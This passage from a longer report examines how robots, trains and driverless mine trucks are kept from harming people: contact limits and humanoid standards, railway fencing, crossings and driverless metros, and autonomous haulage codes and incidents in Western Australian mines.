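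Each contact has to stay within limits on both force and pressure. The force limit is usually reached first when a broad or padded surface hits someone, and the pressure limit when the surface is small or sharp. If an arm pushes with 100 N, about the weight of a 10 kg bag, the pressure is 10 N/cm² through a pad of 10 square centimetres and 10,000 N/cm² through a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre. The screwdriver would pierce a hand and the pad may leave no mark, even though the robot's motors and force sensors register the same push in both cases.

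The workpiece can undo the protection in the same way. A metal sheet has sharp edges that the bare arm lacks, and a heavy part adds energy. If the moving parts of an arm act like a 10 kg mass, they carry 1.25 J at half a metre per second, and a 10 kg casting in the gripper doubles that. Guidance on grippers and other tools used to be in a separate technical report. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025) lists the move of this guidance into the main standard among the key changes.

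The 2025 standard also creates a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard by themselves, so their controls can be less reliable. All other industrial robots, the vast majority, must meet the usual requirements. The class describes only the robot, so a weak arm holding a scalpel still needs a risk assessment for the scalpel.

Checking contact limits takes more work than calculating a distance. ISO's text has a mandatory four-page annex on separation distance, and 28 pages of annexes that offer guidance on contact limits and how to validate them. The checks also have to account for the body part at risk, because some parts tolerate less force than others.

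Companies often deal with this by running the robot everywhere at the lowest speed that any possible contact would require. This is safe but slow. A movement that takes 6 seconds at 1 m/s takes 24 seconds at 0.25 m/s. Bricher and Müller tried a mixture of methods on a screwing task, running the robot faster while people were at a distance and slowing it to a speed safe for contact when they came close. The robot never had to stop, and the cycle was up to 15% shorter than with conventional safety equipment. They tested few people and only one kind of task, so the result suggests only that better sensing can recover some of the lost time.

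### Robots that fall when the power goes

A humanoid robot can fall over when its power fails, because its motors keep it upright by constantly correcting its balance. Walking robots therefore don't fit the assumption behind nearly every safeguard described so far, that cutting the power makes a machine safer.

A robot that falls over when it loses power needs more separation from people. Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall loses power and takes a second to hit the floor. It can land anywhere within about 1.7 m of its feet, and a person walking towards it covers 1.6 m in that second. Together these distances make 3.3 m, compared with the 1.19 m needed for the arm in the earlier example. Allowances for reaction time, the robot's forward motion and sensor error would add to the 3.3 m.

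A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m up would release about 620 J in a fall, hundreds of times the energy of the slow arm with its casting. Limiting the force in the robot's hands does not reduce that energy. The full-body touch sensing that Pucci discusses in the interview can help a robot notice that it has bumped into someone, but it does not keep the robot from falling.

A designer can make a humanoid robot crouch or kneel before the power goes off. This is probably the best available safe state, but it takes time and depends on the controller, motors and battery, any of which may have failed. An emergency stop on a humanoid therefore cannot simply cut the power, as it does on a robot arm.

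The engineering association IEEE (2025) says most existing standards were written for robots that are fixed or stable when still. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces. Companies were already using self-balancing machines when ISO received the proposal.

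The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, and experts were still commenting on the text, according to ISO's project page. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 and was planned to take three years. That would put publication around July 2028, after a wider vote and final approval.

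Part 1 covers only the robot. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is to follow. For fixed arms, the equivalent part contains the rules on layout, tools and separation distance, so a factory that wants to put a humanoid among its workers will have to wait longer for the more useful part. The draft does not cover homes or places open to the public.

Humanoids in factories still seem to work mostly inside guarded areas. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) predicted in October that they would leave their cages within 18 months, and reported that Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X already had large advance orders for robots meant to work beside people. This is a journalist's forecast, not a count of sites. If it is right, humanoids will be working among people by about April 2028, a few months before even the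 first part of the standard is due.

Koetsier also reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data, thinks humanoids are about a decade behind autonomous vehicles in the systems for learning from failures. iMerit has an interest in selling such systems, but Cass is right that a polished demonstration is weak evidence of safety, because it shows the robot under good conditions and the danger lies in the rare bad ones. Until developers can prove that a humanoid will not fall on someone, keeping people out of its reach is the sensible choice.

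### Whether removing the fence is worth it

The usual arguments for removing fences are that it saves space, makes a factory easier to rearrange and lets people and robots share a task. The last is the strongest, because a fence between the worker and the robot would make both the door insulation work at BMW and the mixed fastening work in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* impractical.

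The saving in space is less certain. An arm with a reach of 1 m sweeps a circle of about 3 square metres, and a fence can stand just outside it. If the arm is to run at 1 m/s without slowing for anyone, the formula adds 1.19 m all round, and the circle grows to about 15 square metres. People can still walk through this area, unlike a fenced one, but the robot slows or stops each time they do. That trade is worthwhile in a quiet corner of a factory, but beside a busy aisle the robot may spend much of its day waiting. Ordinary scanners make this worse because they cannot tell a person from a passing cart. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* notes that most improvements in operator safety have made these systems less efficient, which makes companies less willing to adopt them.

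Flexibility also has limits. Without posts to unbolt, an unfenced robot takes an afternoon less to move than a fenced one, but a new tool, part or program can change the contact pressure or the stopping distance. The company then has to repeat the assessment, because otherwise it has no proof that the robot is still safe.

Most factories have kept their conventional robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics, reports a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and more than 600,000 installed that year, but doesn't give the share that are collaborative robots (cobots). More than 95% of the robots installed between 2017 and 2019 were traditional, according to *Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration*. Forecasts for 2025 put cobots at just under 10% of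 shipments. If their share has never been higher, fewer than half a million of the 5 million robots are cobots.

These figures count models sold, and none of them includes how many cobots still run behind guards, so they cannot show how common unfenced work is. A company may buy a cobot because it is cheap and easy to program, then have to put it behind a guard because it carries a sharp tool or runs fast. A large conventional robot can work without a fence if scanners keep people at a distance.

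Injury data are even scarcer. In 2016 Murashov and colleagues found few detailed reports of robot incidents of any kind and relied on a 1987 analysis of 32 cases. Of those injured, 23 were line workers, 6 maintenance workers and 3 programmers. Poor workplace design contributed to 20 of the injuries and human error to 13. The cases date from well before the first cobots, but the finding about design is still relevant to force-limited robots, which can clamp a hand against a badly placed fixture.

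Layne's count of US deaths cannot show whether cobots are safer than other robots, and even a complete and current count would take a long time to reveal a problem. Layne found about 1.6 deaths a year for all robots together. If cobots made up a tenth of American robots and were exactly as deadly as the rest, they would account for roughly one death every six years. Several years without a death would therefore be weak evidence that they are safer.

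Minor injuries would show a difference between fenced and unfenced robots sooner than severe ones, because contact with force-limited robots is likely to be frequent and mild. But OSHA's severe-injury reports leave out lesser injuries such as a bruised forearm. A useful study would compare similar tasks with and without fences, and record every contact and the hours people spent within reach of the robot.

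## Railways: a reserved path with controlled crossings

A robot arm that stops in 0.3 s can work among people if its sensors cover a few metres around it, but a train cannot, because it needs much more distance to stop and cannot steer around anything. At 160 km/h, braking at 0.7 m/s², it travels about 1.4 km before stopping, and on a curve or in fog the driver sees much less than that. A driver who spots someone on the rails can brake and sound the horn, but the train often hits the person anyway.

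Railways use a right-of-way, a strip of land reserved for one kind of traffic, and try to keep it clear before trains arrive. Fences keep people and animals off the strip, and closing a line to trains protects workers on it. Block working and interlocked signals keep trains from hitting each other.

### The fence and the signals

Britain made railway fencing a legal duty in 1842. The *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* specified that companies had to put up and maintain "sufficient posts, rails, hedges, ditches, mounds, or other fences" between the line and the land beside it. The duty was meant to protect neighbouring landowners, whose animals might otherwise stray. In the Irish case *Mulhall and Another* (vLex), sheep wandered through bad fences onto a railway and from there onto a farmer's crops, and the court held the railway company liable.

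The same section of the Act required gates, bridges and passages wherever the railway interrupted the use of the land. Section 75 set a penalty of up to forty shillings for anyone who failed to fasten a gate after passing through. Some farm crossings in Britain still rely on users to open and close the gates.

Block working keeps trains apart from each other by dividing the line into sections and letting only one train at a time into each. The signal at the entrance to a section stays red until the train ahead has left. Early railways instead sent a second train after a fixed number of minutes, which is dangerous if the first one stops or rolls back. At Armagh in 1889, carriages detached from a stalled excursion train ran back down a hill into the train behind, and about 80 people died. Parliament made block working compulsory on passenger lines that year.

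Interlocking links the signals to the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. A signaller cannot clear a signal while the points are set wrongly or another train has permission to cross the same route. The equipment detects trains but not people, so a signal can turn green while someone is standing on the rails.

Safety on a reserved path also depends on the brakes. At Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, a train slid past the loop where it should have waited and collided head-on with another at about 30 mph, killing one passenger. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator, cites slippery rails, the train's approach speed and a failure of the equipment that drops sand for grip.

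### Closing the line for workers

Track workers work inside the fence. British crews used to work beside moving trains while a colleague kept watch and shouted a warning, so their lives depended on one person's attention. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, has moved from this towards blocking the line, which means signallers keep trains out of an agreed stretch for an agreed time.

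RAIB reports that the change has made track work safer, but near misses continue. In several recent cases, workers misunderstood which lines were blocked, where the safe area ended or when the block applied. In March 2026 a train killed a track worker in Hertfordshire, and RAIB is still investigating. Across the EU, nearly 30 railway workers die each year, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Progress on safety and interoperability* (2026).

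A line block is weaker than lockout in a robot cell, where workers hold the keys to their own padlocks. A track worker depends on a signaller who may be many kilometres away, and both must have the same piece of track in mind. On some lines, crews can clip a device across the rails that makes the signalling treat the track as occupied. This device is closer to a padlock because the workers control it.

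### How metros came to run without drivers

A train driver's two main safety tasks are obeying the signals and watching the track. The first was fairly easy to automate. The train receives a limit on how far and how fast it may go, and a computer applies the brakes before the train exceeds either. Watching for people is much harder to automate, and developers of driverless cars have worked on it for decades. A metro in a tunnel or on a viaduct can mostly avoid the problem because few people can reach the track.

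IEC 62290, the international standard for controlling urban trains, describes grades of automation. Below the first grade, the driver drives on sight, as on most trams.

- **GoA1:** a driver runs the train, and equipment brakes it if it goes too fast or too far.
- **GoA2:** the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and starts each departure.
- **GoA3:** nobody sits at the front, but an attendant on board can work the doors and deal with emergencies.
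- **GoA4:** the train runs with no staff on board.

Moving from GoA2 to GoA3 removes the person looking out of the front window, so the railway has to keep people off the track or detect them automatically.

Kobe opened its driverless Port Liner in 1981, and Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. Both lines had their own closed track, with doors along the platform edge. Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and its cars had to share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers.

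Metro passengers come closest to a moving train at the platform. Platform doors work like the interlocked gate of a robot cell. They open once a train has stopped in the right place, and the train cannot leave until they have closed. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985 without such doors, uses sensors beside the platforms to stop trains when somebody gets onto the track. Sensors are easier than doors to add to an old station, but a train is still likely to hit a person who falls just in front of it.

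A weakness of GoA2 is that it relies on the operator's alertness, which a platform door does not. RAIB investigated the death of a passenger who fell onto the track at Stratford, on London's largely automatic Jubilee line, and raised the question of how well operators of such trains pay attention. Andrew Hall, the chief inspector, writes that designers often automate the easy parts of a task and leave the rest to people, who are bad at watching a machine for hours and then reacting at once.

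Hong Kong provided a good test of platform screen doors because one of its two rail operators, the MTR, began fitting them to its underground stations in 2002, while the other, the KCR, left nearly all its platforms open. *Evaluating the effectiveness of barrier installation for preventing railway suicides in Hong Kong* (Law, Yip and colleagues, 2009) compared suicides on the two systems before and after the change. Suicides on the MTR fell by about 60%, with no clear sign that people went to the open platforms instead. The KCR served different districts, so the comparison was imperfect, but a citywide fall in suicides should have shown up there too. The MTR's above-ground platforms were still open, which probably limited the effect.

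Doors also need repairs, sometimes from the track side. In 2016 a train at Guui station in Seoul killed a 19-year-old mechanic who was fixing a door.

### The level crossing

Unlike the rest of the line, a level crossing is shared with road traffic. Trains and road users take turns, and the train always goes first because it cannot stop in time to give way. US rules require warning lights to start at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. A train at 110 mph (177 km/h) covers just under 1 km in that time but needs 1.7 km to stop at the braking rate used above. With the minimum warning, the train is therefore already too close to stop when the lights begin to flash.

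The death figures show that much of the danger is to people outside the train. The table excludes suicides. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) records 2,357 of them on EU railways in 2024.

| People killed in rail accidents | EU, 2024 | US, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trespassers | 492 | 663 |
| At level crossings | 191 | 263 |
| Railway staff | about 28 | 8 |
| Passengers | 16 | 2 |
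| All, including others | 750 | 954 |

The EU staff figure comes from the 3.7% share in Cyprus Mail's *EU railway fatalities fall 10.8 per cent to 750 deaths* (2025). The American data on crossing deaths come from Operation Lifesaver's *Collisions & Casualties by Year* (2025), and the other American figures come from the National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries*.

Trespassers and people at crossings made up 91% of the dead in the EU and 97% in the US. Americans travel far less by rail than Europeans, so the two passenger deaths in the US do not show that American trains are safer. A single crash can also change the passenger figure, whereas trespass and crossing deaths mostly happen one or two at a time. In 2023, 54 passengers died in the EU, 49 of them in a head-on collision at Tempi in Greece.

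ABC 17 News' *Train crossings continued to kill Missourians in 2025* reports 268 US crossing deaths in 2025. Operation Lifesaver's *Trespassing Casualties by State* (2026) gives a preliminary count of 789 trespass deaths for the same year. It does not state whether that count includes suicides, so the figure does not prove a rise from 663 the year before.

Deaths at American railway crossings fell from 728 in 1981 to 249 in 2009, but have mostly stayed between 230 and 290 a year since. Railroads have kept upgrading crossings. The Association of American Railroads' *How Safe Are Freight Railroads* reports 11% fewer public crossings than in 2005 and 43% more with gates. Estimating how many deaths those gates prevented would also require figures for how many cars and trains use each crossing.

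Gates work only if road users obey them. In Belgium, road users who cross on red cause about 60% of crossing accidents, according to The Brussels Times' *'Historically low': Number of level crossing accidents drops in Belgium*. People also die at passive crossings, which have no lights or barriers and where people must judge whether a train is coming. Signallers make mistakes too. At Redcar, a train and a car entered a crossing at the same time while the barriers were open, and RAIB attributed the danger to the signaller's actions.

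### The Shinkansen and Brightline

Japan built its first high-speed line, the Tokaido Shinkansen, on new track with no level crossings. JR Central's *About the Shinkansen* reports that no accident has killed or injured a passenger on board since the line opened in 1964, over about 7 billion journeys. That record does not cover people outside the train, such as a student who was dragged to his death at Mishima station in 1995 after a door caught his hand.

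Crossing-free track only partly explains the Shinkansen's safety record. Nippon.com's *Safety and Convenience* gives most of the credit to automatic train control, which slows a train as it nears another on the same track. The article's claim that no passenger has been killed in a derailment or collision covers only the "full-standard" network, which excludes the Yamagata and Akita lines. On those lines, Shinkansen trains leave the dedicated track for converted older railways with level crossings, where they run at no more than 130 km/h, less than half their top speed elsewhere.

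Brightline, a private passenger railway in Florida, chose the cheaper option. Between Miami and Cocoa it shares an old freight corridor through some of the state's most crowded towns. According to WLRN (2025), a public radio station, 96% of the crossings on Brightline's network are at street level. US rules ban level crossings only for trains faster than 125 mph, and Brightline runs at up to 79 mph in the south and 110 mph farther north.

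*Killer Train*, a year-long investigation by Wallman, Leibowitz and colleagues for WLRN and the Miami Herald, found that Brightline trains had killed 182 people by July 2025. Of these, 158 were on foot or on bicycles, and about 60% were not at a crossing. Brightline trains killed about 24 people per million train miles, compared with 13 for the slower freight trains on the same corridor. By February 2026 the toll was at least 200, according to Miami Herald reporter Cetoute (2026).

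Brightline argues that more than half the deaths were confirmed or suspected suicides and that the rest involved illegal or reckless behaviour. Medical examiners had ruled 41% of the first 182 to be suicides. The company is right that most of these people should not have been where they were, but that is a weak defence of the design. In 2014 a federal engineer, Frank Frey, walked the route, found that trespassing had reached "epidemic" levels and urged Brightline to fence it. The company resisted, though its vice president of operations now calls fencing "common sense".

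JR Central's figure of zero deaths in Japan covers passengers, whereas nearly all the people killed on Brightline in Florida were outside the train. Brightline's stretch between Cocoa and Orlando allows a fairer comparison. Trains run fastest there, at up to 125 mph, but the track is fenced and has no crossings, and nobody had died on it by July 2025. However, that stretch had been open for less than two years and runs through emptier country, so the absence of deaths cannot be credited entirely to the fence.

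Federal money has begun to pay for improvements on the older part of the route. Collisions and trespassing incidents fell by 30% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Increasing Safety* (2026). By early June, crews had upgraded 173 of 327 crossings. The fall is encouraging, but the figure covers three months, counts incidents rather than deaths, and comes from the department that funded the work.

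### Driverless ore trains in Western Australia

Rio Tinto, a mining company, runs the largest trains ever to operate without drivers. Its AutoHaul system carries iron ore from mines in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia, to ports about 300 km away. A typical train is 2.5 km long and weighs 28,000 tonnes, according to *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and other engineers at Hitachi, which helped build the system. Controllers in Perth, more than 1,500 km away, set the routes. The trains have run at GoA4 since 2018.

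Rio Tinto's driverless trains cross public roads, unlike a metro on closed track. In 2022 their network included 47 public level crossings with active warnings, according to *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022). Hughes, a signalling engineer at the company, puts the weight of a loaded train at about 37,000 tonnes and its stopping distance at more than 700 m.

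Laser scanners monitor the ground between the barriers at each of these crossings. If something stays there too long, the system signals an approaching train to stop. Two cameras let a controller see what is in the way, and street lights switch on to keep the picture clear at night. Other sensors check that the warning lamps work and that the barriers move at the right speed. Once, when the lamps on one circuit failed, the system stopped a train before it reached the crossing.

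Hughes describes a truck that stayed on a crossing too long, and the train stopped about 55 m short. In another case, a vehicle drove around the barriers and the train braked automatically. Dust, animals, vegetation, low sun and reflections from the barriers make detection harder, and a false alarm can halt a very long train.

The lasers cannot help when a vehicle drives onto the crossing just ahead of the train. At 70 km/h, a train covers its last 700 m in 36 seconds, so it cannot stop in time for an obstruction that appears later than that. A train driver would have the same problem, and Hughes notes that drivers who try to intervene rarely succeed. Removing the driver may therefore barely reduce the chance of avoiding a collision. But it also leaves nobody on board to witness one, so in country this remote, Rio Tinto needed collision sensors on the train to be sure of learning that one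 had happened.

Rio Tinto says the $940 million programme reduces risk at crossings, but confirming that from collision counts will take a long time. Australia had 244 collisions in five years at its more than 20,000 crossings. At that average rate, 47 crossings would see about one collision a decade. A more certain benefit is that fewer people are exposed to road traffic, because the company no longer has to drive train crews to and from trains in mid-journey. Those trips used to total almost 1.5 million km a year.

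### What fences and bridges cost

A bridge completely separates road traffic from trains. In the Pilbara, a 34-metre road bridge over the mining company BHP's ore line replaced the level crossing at Buttweld Road in 2022, according to Main Roads Western Australia. Replacing every crossing with a bridge would be very hard to justify by the lives saved. The US has more than 200,000 crossings and about 263 deaths a year at them, or roughly one death per crossing every 760 years.

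The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it appraises projects. At that value, a bridge that costs $30 million and lasts 50 years would have to prevent one death about every 22 years to justify its cost by the lives saved alone. That is 35 times the average death rate at a crossing, but some crossings are well above it. One in Pompano Beach, on Brightline's route, has had four deaths since 2017, though some may have been suicides that a road bridge would not have stopped. Bridges also save drivers from waiting at the barriers, which can justify building one on a busy road with few accidents.

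Better gates are a cheaper option. Barriers across all four approach and exit lanes, with a raised divider in the middle of the road, leave drivers no easy way around. They have cut violations by as much as 98%, according to *Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* (2026). Deaths would probably fall by less, because some crashes involve cars that stall or get stuck on the rails. In 2025, about 100 of Brightline's crossings still had barriers across only the approach lanes.

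Fences look like the best value of all on a line like Brightline's. The grant application covered 33 miles of fencing and planting for nearly $19 million, the Miami Herald reports, so preventing two deaths over the fence's lifetime would more than cover the cost of building it. Between August 2022, when the grant was approved, and late 2025, Brightline trains killed 119 people, and most of the fencing had still not been built. If 60% of them died away from crossings, as in the earlier count, and a fence had prevented only one in ten of those deaths, it would have saved seven lives. Maintenance adds to the cost, and people have knocked down a fence near Brightline's Aventura station three times.

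They do so partly because a railway divides the places it passes through, and a fence makes it harder to cross. From one cul-de-sac in Palm Beach Gardens, the legal walk to a nearby mall involves a 1.5-mile detour that takes about half an hour. Danny Black was taking a worn path through the grass that saved several blocks when a train killed him in North Miami in 2023. Closing a dangerous level crossing also makes the railway harder to cross, and cities along the route have resisted closures.

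The Shinkansen avoids much of this by running on viaducts, which people can walk under, but that requires a new line and a lot of money. On an existing railway, worn paths show where people want to cross. A footbridge or underpass there costs more than more fencing, but it gives people less reason to break through.

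## Mines: controlled zones that people must sometimes enter

Open-pit mines with driverless trucks control entry at the edge of the area where the trucks work, but inside it the trucks share the roads with vehicles driven by people. The roads are hard to fence off the way a railway fences its track, because they move as the pit deepens and people have to drive graders, water carts and service vehicles among the trucks.

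### How a driverless truck finds its way

A haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, and a large one weighs about 500 tonnes when full. In an autonomous haulage system the truck has no driver, and staff in a control room do much of the planning that drivers used to do. A builder draws the roads, junctions and dumping points on a digital map of the mine, and a controller supervises the trucks and deals with whatever stops them.

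The software assigns each truck a route on the map and clears it to drive one stretch at a time. The truck follows the route by satellite positioning and reports its position over a wireless network. The cleared stretch, called the permission line, works much like a block on a railway, except that it moves forward with the truck.

Laser scanners and radar on the truck detect obstacles that are missing from the map, such as a fallen rock. The truck stops if something is in its way or if it loses contact with the network. Someone then has to find out why it stopped, which can mean driving out to it.

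### Getting into the area

The autonomous area is the part of the mine where driverless machines run and the mine controls entry. Its edge is often a bank of earth or rock, with signs and a few gates. The bank keeps light vehicles from straying in, but protection at the gates depends mainly on permission. Drivers need training for the area, and they radio the control room for clearance before they enter.

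Their vehicles also need a positioning device that broadcasts their location. The system draws a zone around each vehicle, sometimes called a safety bubble, and if the bubble touches a truck's permission line, the truck brakes. A screen in the cab shows the driver where the trucks are and where they are about to go. Vehicles without this equipment need an escort. Many vehicles inside the controlled zone also carry an emergency button that halts the trucks by radio. The bubble surrounds the vehicle, so it doesn't protect a driver who gets out and walks away.

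Crews can also lock a work area in the software so that no driverless truck may enter. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which trucks drove in because someone in a light vehicle forgot to lock the area or did not press the button properly. Lockout in a robot cell is harder to get wrong, because a worker can see whether the padlock is shut.

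Underground mines mostly automate loaders, which scoop up broken rock and carry it along a tunnel. The tunnel may be barely wider than the machine, so a person inside has no room to step aside, and satellite signals do not reach it. Mines therefore usually close off a whole section with gates or light beams at each entrance. If anyone breaks a beam, every driverless machine in the section stops, and none restarts until someone has checked that no people are inside and reset the barrier.

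The underground arrangement is essentially a large robot cell. It is simpler than tracking every vehicle and probably safer, but one person who takes a wrong turn can halt production throughout the section. In an open pit, where people come and go all day, this would stop production too often. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that Li Binghao, who leads a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, expects fully autonomous mines to spread mainly above ground and underground mines to stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future.

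### What the codes ask for

Western Australia's main guidance on these areas is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It is a code of practice, so courts can use it as evidence of what a company should have known, but a company may use another method that is at least as safe.

Under the code, mines should keep driverless trucks apart from crewed vehicles where possible and consider separate roads for light vehicles. They should approve and record every change to the control system, test equipment after repairs, and plan how to shut down the trucks and isolate all or part of the area in an emergency. The mine should be at least as safe as a conventional one, even when communications fail.

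The code defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues, whether the equipment is running or shut down. By that definition, a truck that has stopped but might drive off again is not in a safe state for anyone walking up to it. The code also lists as reportable any truck that starts without clearance or fails to stop on command, but not one that only fails to start.

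The code does not apply to remote operations centres. This gap has become more important since 2015, as mining companies increasingly run their trucks from such centres. Rio Tinto, for example, controls its trucks and driverless ore trains from Perth.

ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, sets safety requirements for the machines and the systems they depend on, including software and site infrastructure. It was still in draft when the code came out, but the group that wrote the code had met ISO's committee in 2014 to keep the two documents consistent. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that the existing standards and guidelines, including these two, pay too little attention to how people and the technology work together.

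In August 2026 the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety issued *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), which covers all mine traffic. Its short section on autonomy lists overwatering of roads as a risk and otherwise refers readers to the 2015 code. Companies must notify the regulator before they automate and show that they can manage the change.

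The new code is more useful on roads and distances between vehicles. It recommends separate roads for heavy and light vehicles where practicable, but warns that extra roads can add risk by creating new junctions. A mine must keep vehicles farther apart than the measured stopping distance of its worst-braking vehicle when fully loaded and travelling at top speed down a slippery road. Where vehicles of different sizes must share a working area, all the machines must stop before support vehicles or pedestrians enter.

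### How far a truck travels before it stops

The 2026 code gives a formula for stopping distance that adds the effect of slope to the calculation used earlier for any machine:

*d* = (*R* + *B*)*V*/3.6 + *V*²/(254(*f* + 0.01*g*))

*R* is the operator's reaction time and *B* the time the brakes take to engage, both in seconds. *V* is the speed in km/h, *f* is the friction factor, and *g* is the gradient in per cent, which is negative downhill. If the mine has no measurements of its own, the code suggests a friction factor of 0.47 for a good, dry road.

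If the driver and brakes together take 2 seconds to respond, a truck at 40 km/h travels 22.2 m before it begins to slow. On a flat, dry road it needs another 13.4 m to stop, for a total of 35.6 m. A driverless truck has no human reaction time, so the table uses an assumed response time of 1 second for its sensors, computer and brakes. The wet-road friction coefficient of 0.25 is also an assumption. A gradient of 10% is the steepest that mines generally accept for a long ramp.

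| Road, at 40 km/h | *f* | *g* | Before braking | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, flat | 0.47 | 0% | 11.1 m | 13.4 m | 24.5 m |
| Dry, downhill | 0.47 | −10% | 11.1 m | 17.0 m | 28.1 m |
| Wet, flat | 0.25 | 0% | 11.1 m | 25.2 m | 36.3 m |
| Wet, downhill | 0.25 | −10% | 11.1 m | 42.0 m | 53.1 m |

The faster response shortens the stopping distance by 11 m, but a wet slope lengthens it by almost 29 m. If the friction factor fell to 0.10 on that slope, the brakes could not stop the truck. Even the dry figures are too low for a full truck, because they are calculated as if its brakes could use all of the road's grip. The code recommends measuring friction on site.

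### A junction that existed only on the map

The water-cart collision happened on a night shift in August 2014. A controller directed an autonomous truck to turn right at a junction and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The junction and the loop were on the digital map, but nobody had marked them on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know the truck was about to turn across his path.

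The water cart's driver tried to swerve, and the truck detected the cart, but the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*. Under the assumptions above, if the cart was also travelling at 40 km/h on a flat, dry road, the two vehicles would have needed about 60 m between them to stop.

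The regulator blamed poor control over changes to the map. The 2015 code, published the following year, lists failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into a real one as a risk to consider. A similar problem occurred in 2018, when someone entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill rig. The rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it and called the control room, and it stopped about 15 m from a crewed drill.

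The water cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but the driver was still not fully aware of that path. Such screens come up repeatedly in the 53 official summaries of autonomous-truck incidents between 2010 and 2021 that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed. One driver misread a truck's position on the screen. Another could not see the truck's path on the screen and was zooming out when the truck's headlights turned towards him. A third was distracted by a screen mounted between the front seats, away from the road.

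The most common type of incident in these summaries was a crewed vehicle entering a truck's permission line. The vehicles collided in seven of these 18 cases. In one of the near misses, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 m from a turning truck and carried on. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, which it did, though it might have slid on a wet road.

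Tracking can also fail when every device works as designed. In 2018 a worker went to collect a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it away manually. Its positioning system took a while to begin broadcasting, and nothing in the cab warned him of the delay. The truck collided with another that was passing from behind.

### Trucks that started again

In December 2019 a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down at a mine in Western Australia. Two autonomous trucks stopped, and two operators went out to drive them away by hand. DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), a report from the state's mines regulator at the time, describes the near miss that followed.

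The two trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact with the network, and the system was holding the trucks clear of those vehicles' safety bubbles. Everyone believed that the trucks themselves had lost contact. Staff deactivated the other vehicles one by one. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous orders. The horns sounded twice and the trucks drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the truck drove past him.

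The trucks were in "exception" mode, which halts them only temporarily, but they should have been suspended before anyone approached. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators did not check them, and the trucks' sensors did not detect a person about to climb aboard. The regulator also criticised the fact that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. Lockout prevents this kind of restart in a robot cell, but here the operators had to reach the truck before they could take control of it.

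A similar restart happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. After communications failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As he was returning, the connection came back, and a truck that had been waiting to be loaded reversed into the excavator. Mining Monthly reports that the operator was unhurt.

Communications also failed before the collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine on 11 February 2019, when a slow-moving driverless truck reversed into a parked one. The company said that nobody was at risk and that the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a press account in which the truck stopped when it lost its connection, detected the parked truck once the Wi-Fi returned,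 stayed still, then reversed into it. They conclude that some kind of failure did occur, and that it could have been serious if an occupied light vehicle had been parked there. Their reading is more convincing than the company's, based on the published details.

A safer design would keep a truck stopped, even after its connection returned, until someone had confirmed that the ground around it was clear. The reset button outside a robot cell serves the same purpose. In a mine, someone may have to drive across the pit to check each truck, so every network fault would lead to more lost production, and the people doing the checks would be exposed to the other trucks more often.

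### Slippery roads

Ten of the 53 official summaries describe trucks losing grip on wet roads. Some of the water comes from the mine's own water carts, which spray the roads to keep dust down. In 2017 an empty truck going down a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h began to slide, left its lane and stopped against a bank of earth. Investigators found that the ramp had received too much water, and data from the truck showed that the truck had operated as designed.

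Rain caused a collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine in March 2019. An empty autonomous truck going about 14 km/h slid into the path of a full one going about 27 km/h. Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mines safety, told the transport magazine ATN that BHP had not slowed the fleet because the weather changed so suddenly. Nobody was hurt, since both trucks were unoccupied. The controller cannot feel the road, so it has to rely on people in the pit to report that it is slippery.

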